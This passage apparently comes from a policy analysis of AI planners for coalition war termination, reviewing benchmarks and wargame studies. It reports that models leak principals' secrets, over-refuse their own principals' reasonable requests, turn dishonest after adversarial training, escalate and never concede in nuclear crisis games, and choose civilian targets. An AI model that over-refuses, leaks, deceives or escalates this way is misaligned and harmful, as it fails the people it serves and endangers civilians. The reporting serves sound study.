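Developers train these models mostly on conversations with one person. Yang and colleagues point out that the training data put every instruction under a single "user" label. The systems they tested had no separate labels for different people, so the researchers wrote each person's name into one block of text and left the model to work out who wanted what.

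Researchers gave 26 models three office tasks. In the first, people with different levels of authority make conflicting requests. For example, a chief executive might order a development project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it. The model lists the requests it accepts and carries them out, and the researchers check simple requirements such as a word limit.

In the second task, the model guards confidential information such as a salary database. It should answer the human resources director and refuse an engineer, who may falsely claim permission or keep pressing for up to ten rounds. In the third, it arranges a meeting between people who may not say when they are free unless asked. Another language model plays the people in both tasks.

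These are the scores of three strong models, out of 100:

| | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out requests that agree | 94.2 | 94.2 | 92.4 |
| Carrying out requests that conflict | 91.2 | 86.8 | 82.0 |
| Keeping secrets | 98.1 | 99.9 | 97.0 |
| Answering people entitled to an answer | 92.9 | 60.4 | 72.8 |
| Arranging a valid meeting | 80.1 | 68.5 | 68.4 |

GPT-5.6-Sol kept almost every secret, but it also withheld information from many people who had a right to it. Claude Sonnet 5 answered these people more often, but its secrecy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Such declines were usually steepest in the first six rounds and then levelled off, so a longer conversation would not necessarily lead to many more leaks.

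GLM-5.3 had the highest success rate at arranging meetings, but it still failed one time in five. Some failures came from assuming that a person was free without asking. Larger groups made the task harder.

To test whether the number of people caused these problems, the researchers reran the tasks on four older models with only one person speaking. Success at arranging meetings rose by 15 to 32 points when a single organiser answered from everybody's calendars. The calendars had not changed, so most of the difficulty came from keeping track of separate people. A planner that collected each government's terms separately would face the same difficulty, and a mistake could make it miss an ending that every partner would accept.

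The evidence on conflicting orders is less clear. When the researchers gave each model only the top-ranking person's request, accuracy rose for the two weaker models, barely changed for GPT-5.2 and fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the drop in the table may therefore come from harder tasks rather than from the conflict.

In another check, the researchers usually gave the highest authority to someone with a junior job title and stated that authority didn't depend on titles. Three of the four models followed the stated order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly relied on the titles. A planner with that habit might favour a great power over a smaller partner even if their agreement gave them equal standing.

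The first two tasks test whether a model obeys a ranking or a list of permissions written by someone else. People have more equal standing in the meeting task, but a correct answer has to suit everyone who must attend, so the task resembles finding R when all three partners accept it. None of the tasks shows what a model would do if A accepted only W and X while C accepted only S and R. Yang and colleagues leave that kind of weighing to future work. Developers have since released newer models, which may score better.

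### Guarding a government's lowest terms

If each government had its own agent, the agent would have to keep secrets from the party it was talking to. Li and Shi's PrincipalBench tests how well agents do this. In one of its 75 tasks, an agent sells a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000 but would accept $12,000. The agent can fail by revealing the minimum, giving in to an ultimatum, or hinting that the owner is in a hurry. It can also fail by refusing a reasonable request from the owner, such as a summary of the owner's own notes.

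Nine of the 13 models that Li and Shi compared failed in about 20% of trials or fewer. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%, almost always because they refused too much, and GLM-4.6 fell in between. A government would soon notice an agent that refused to help, but leaks would be harder to spot, and the better models still leaked. On 24 tasks that Li and Shi wrote after they had finished training their own models, the more selective models revealed a withheld fact in 18% of conversations and a private limit in 9%. Not every task included a limit to protect, so the risk of an agent revealing a government's lowest acceptable terms could be higher than 9%.

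Li and Shi gave the agents seven rules, the first of which was to treat the other party as a stranger whose claims prove nothing. The rules cut one model's failures from 25% to 12%, but they also made agents mistake their own principal for the opponent. In 12 trials designed to provoke this mistake, an agent made it nine times. Labelling each message with the kind of person who sent it reduced that to three. A coalition could use ordinary software to verify the sender and add the label. Yang and colleagues likewise recommend checking permissions outside the model.

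Li and Shi also cite Anthropic's finding that training its model Claude Opus 4.7 to withstand hostile agents contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Governments that each want a tough negotiator may therefore end up with agents that mislead the mediator.

The opponent in PrincipalBench is always another language model, and experienced diplomats might extract more. The benchmark also gives each agent only one principal at a time, so it provides little evidence about a single planner that holds every partner's secrets.

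### Planning tools in military use

The best-known American programme is Thunderforge, run by the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists it among several US projects that use language models to support decisions. In March 2025 the unit awarded the contract to a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The unit wanted a system that would process large amounts of operational data, draft plans and orders, and test courses of action in automated wargames, with people overseeing the results. The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

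By October 2026 both commands were using AI agents through Thunderforge, according to Newsroom America's *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026). The agents could build a simulation in hours, a job that used to take specialists weeks. In a test by an unnamed research organisation, planning teams finished their mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, and their work was at least as good. The figure appears alongside a promotion for an e-book from Scale AI, which sells the system and so has an interest in the result. The time saving also applies only to mission analysis, the first part of planning, before staffs develop and compare courses of action.

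*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports continuing concern about how much power such software should have and who governs it. During the war with Iran, technical specialists sat beside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world, and built prototypes of dozens of applications, according to *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that a senior US Air Force official said on 30 November that AI would transform wargames in the coming years.

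In 2025, NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for its operational headquarters. Maven combines data from many sources into one picture and helps staff find and track targets. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) cites reports that the US version has used Claude to analyse intelligence and rank potential targets. Many governments share NATO's system, but the staff who use it work for a commander with a single set of agreed orders, so they serve a collective principal, in the terms used earlier.

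Park and colleagues propose a more complete planner, based on published military doctrine. It would analyse the mission, starting from objectives, constraints and resources, then develop courses of action, test them in simulations and select the best one. The process supports one commander and staff.

The Defense Innovation Unit's announcements about Thunderforge cover operational data, draft orders and wargames, but not separate termination conditions from several governments. A military could have built a planner that accepts such conditions without announcing it, because armed forces disclose few technical details, as Park and colleagues point out. But the tools they do describe are used after someone has decided what the war is for. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) reports that NATO also had research groups studying military uses of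 language models in early 2025.

### Whether models stop or concede

A planner that recommends when to stop fighting must be able to recommend settling for less than victory. Language models have seldom recommended this in wargames.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Each turn, a model chose from a list of actions ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. At most, they reduced the violence. Payne also found that the models pressed on more often than they recognised a good moment to stop.

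Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other two models when there was no deadline, but it escalated sharply and won 75% of its games when there was one. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect in a simpler game. War broke out in 65% of the basic games, and in every game where the models knew that play would last exactly ten periods. One explanation is that restraint in the last period earns no future reward, which weakens the reason for restraint in every earlier period. Coalitions have many deadlines, such as elections and expiring mandates, and mentioning one to a planner could change its advice about whether to fight on.

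War was also more common with more parties (81.3%) and less common when the models could communicate (42.5%). These parties were rivals, not coalition partners, so the first figure doesn't show that a larger coalition would fight longer.

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) describes a two-player war game played by 15 models. Players could offer peace or a ceasefire, or issue an ultimatum with terms of surrender. Over 54 matches, they accepted one of 14 peace offers, three of 46 ceasefire offers and three of 59 ultimatums.

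The scoring made many of these refusals sensible. A win earned three points and a peace only one, so a model that thought it had a good chance of winning did better to refuse. A ceasefire stopped ordinary attacks for three turns but still allowed a nuclear launch, so it gave the opponent time to finish a bomb. The one peace came when GLM 5.2 had fallen far behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed to have the 25 units of uranium needed for a bomb, when it had 24, and GLM 5.2 accepted a draw. So at least one model could settle for less when it believed it was losing and the rules made that worthwhile.

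Payne's results are harder to explain by scoring, but his scenarios also pushed the models towards fighting. In some, he told them that a chance would not come again, or that they could lose allies by backing down. He cast them as leaders trying to win, whereas a planner would advise governments that might prefer a compromise. These experiments give a coalition reason to test its planner on cases where the right answer is to concede, though they do not establish that a model would give bad advice about stopping.

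Small changes to the instructions can have large effects. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, had one small model play eight countries for 14 simulated days. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked the model to write down ideas for de-escalation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57%. Making its output less random cut the score by 48%. They take these results as evidence that users can control escalation. In a coalition, whoever writes the planner's instructions can also quietly make it more or less likely to recommend stopping, so the partners should agree on that text as carefully as they agree on a mandate.

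### When partners get different advice

A shared planner should give two partners the same assessment of the same facts. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios about international disputes, swapping the country names to produce more than 66,000 questions. All seven showed some bias by country, and they often recommended milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The models date from 2024, but a coalition could test a newer one the same way, by swapping the partners' names and comparing the answers.

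Partners may also ask in different languages. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) examines the effect of language with a game in which only one of two countries has nuclear weapons and launching them is always the winning move. Nine models advise that country after the same series of events, and only the language of the prompt changes.

An AI system may give even the same person different answers. When Johansson and Riihonen repeated a conversation with Microsoft Copilot on another day, its suggestions changed for no apparent reason. Partners that compared their answers might suspect from such a difference that somebody had tampered with the planner.

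### Who answers for the advice

The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare makes a state responsible for all acts committed by members of its armed forces. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility similarly attribute the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, to that state. A government could not excuse an unlawful strike by saying that a planner had recommended it.

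A state can remain responsible for its troops' actions after putting them under a joint command. In July 1995, Dutch soldiers in a UN force made three Bosnian Muslim men leave the peacekeepers' compound at Srebrenica, and Bosnian Serb forces killed the men. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the Netherlands was responsible because it had effective control over its soldiers' actions there, even though they served under the UN.

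A government that let a planner direct its troops without review would risk having to answer for decisions it had never examined, including serious errors. Drinkall tested three models in 90 simulated crises, and all three chose civilian targets. Llama 3.1 chose about 3.5 per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 chose fewer than one. Those models are now old, but the difference between them suggests that a coalition's choice of model could affect how often its members face legal trouble.

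Under the Commission's articles, a state is also responsible if it knowingly helps another state commit an act that would be unlawful for both. If B supplied the intelligence behind a recommendation that A carried out, B would want to know what A had used that intelligence for.

Each government has strong reasons to require its own approval before its forces act on a shared recommendation. Approval takes time, and tools that produce targets within seconds will create pressure to skip it. Governments could approve some kinds of action in advance, such as defending the existing front, but require a separate decision before any change of aim, such as moving on from restoring the border to disarming the enemy.

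### What the records would have to contain

A government that has to defend its decision later needs to show what the planner recommended and why its officials agreed. It can't rely on asking the planner again. Ricci notes that rerunning one of his matches from the same starting map produces a different game, because the models' choices are partly random. The government must therefore record the recommendation, the model's version and instructions, the intelligence it used and the name of the official who approved the action.

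Such a record would also contain the partners' secrets. If investigators in A could open the whole file, A would learn the lowest terms that B and C had entered. The partners could keep a joint record of the agreed instructions and the recommendations, while each government kept a separate record of its own demands and its reasons for approval. They would need to agree in advance on who could compare the files after a disaster. Yang and colleagues argue that each user should have a separate, auditable record and be able to contest an assistant's decisions.

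### If one partner refuses

A partner's refusal does not always threaten a plan, because the planner could reassign the task, as NATO's commander did in Libya when a country turned down a target. But if the refusal changes the plan, the planner should not assume the other partners still approve.

Suppose A and B have approved disarming the enemy (W) on the understanding that C will provide its bases, and C then refuses. The earlier calculation showed that losing the bases could change the choice under Nash's rule from W to restoring the border (R). The planner should therefore cancel the existing approvals, recalculate without the bases and submit the new plan to both governments.

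C may have refused for legal reasons or to bargain for more compensation, and the planner could not easily tell which. Demanding a detailed legal explanation might force C to reveal intelligence or private advice. C's refusal should therefore take effect for its own forces without any explanation, though the other partners could still ask for one before offering compensation.

### New instructions after an election

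A new government can change a country's war aims, as Zapatero's did when it withdrew Spain's troops from Iraq in 2004. The planner should then replace the country's old condition for ending the war with the new one. If it averaged the two, or kept the old one as background, a government that voters had removed would still influence the war. Ordinary software should establish who may give instructions for each country, so that a former minister loses access on leaving office.

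The period between governments is harder to handle. In Israel in November 2026, a planner that took instructions from whoever held office would have followed the caretaker, Netanyahu, who wanted to attack Iran, and ignored Eisenkot's objections. A coalition could agree beforehand that a caretaker may continue to defend its country but may not expand the war aims already entered in the planner. Each country would have to accept that limit for itself, because its partners have no right to decide who speaks for it.

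An election also raises a problem for plans that shift weight towards the partner with the better forecasts. Suppose A has lost weight because the enemy's army held out longer than A forecast. A new government in A might say it had never believed the forecast and ask for the original weight back. If the planner agreed, A could escape a losing bet by changing its government, and B would have little reason to make such a bet again. The new government could still withdraw its troops, and it should be free to change A's demands at once, but it should get the weight back only if B consents.
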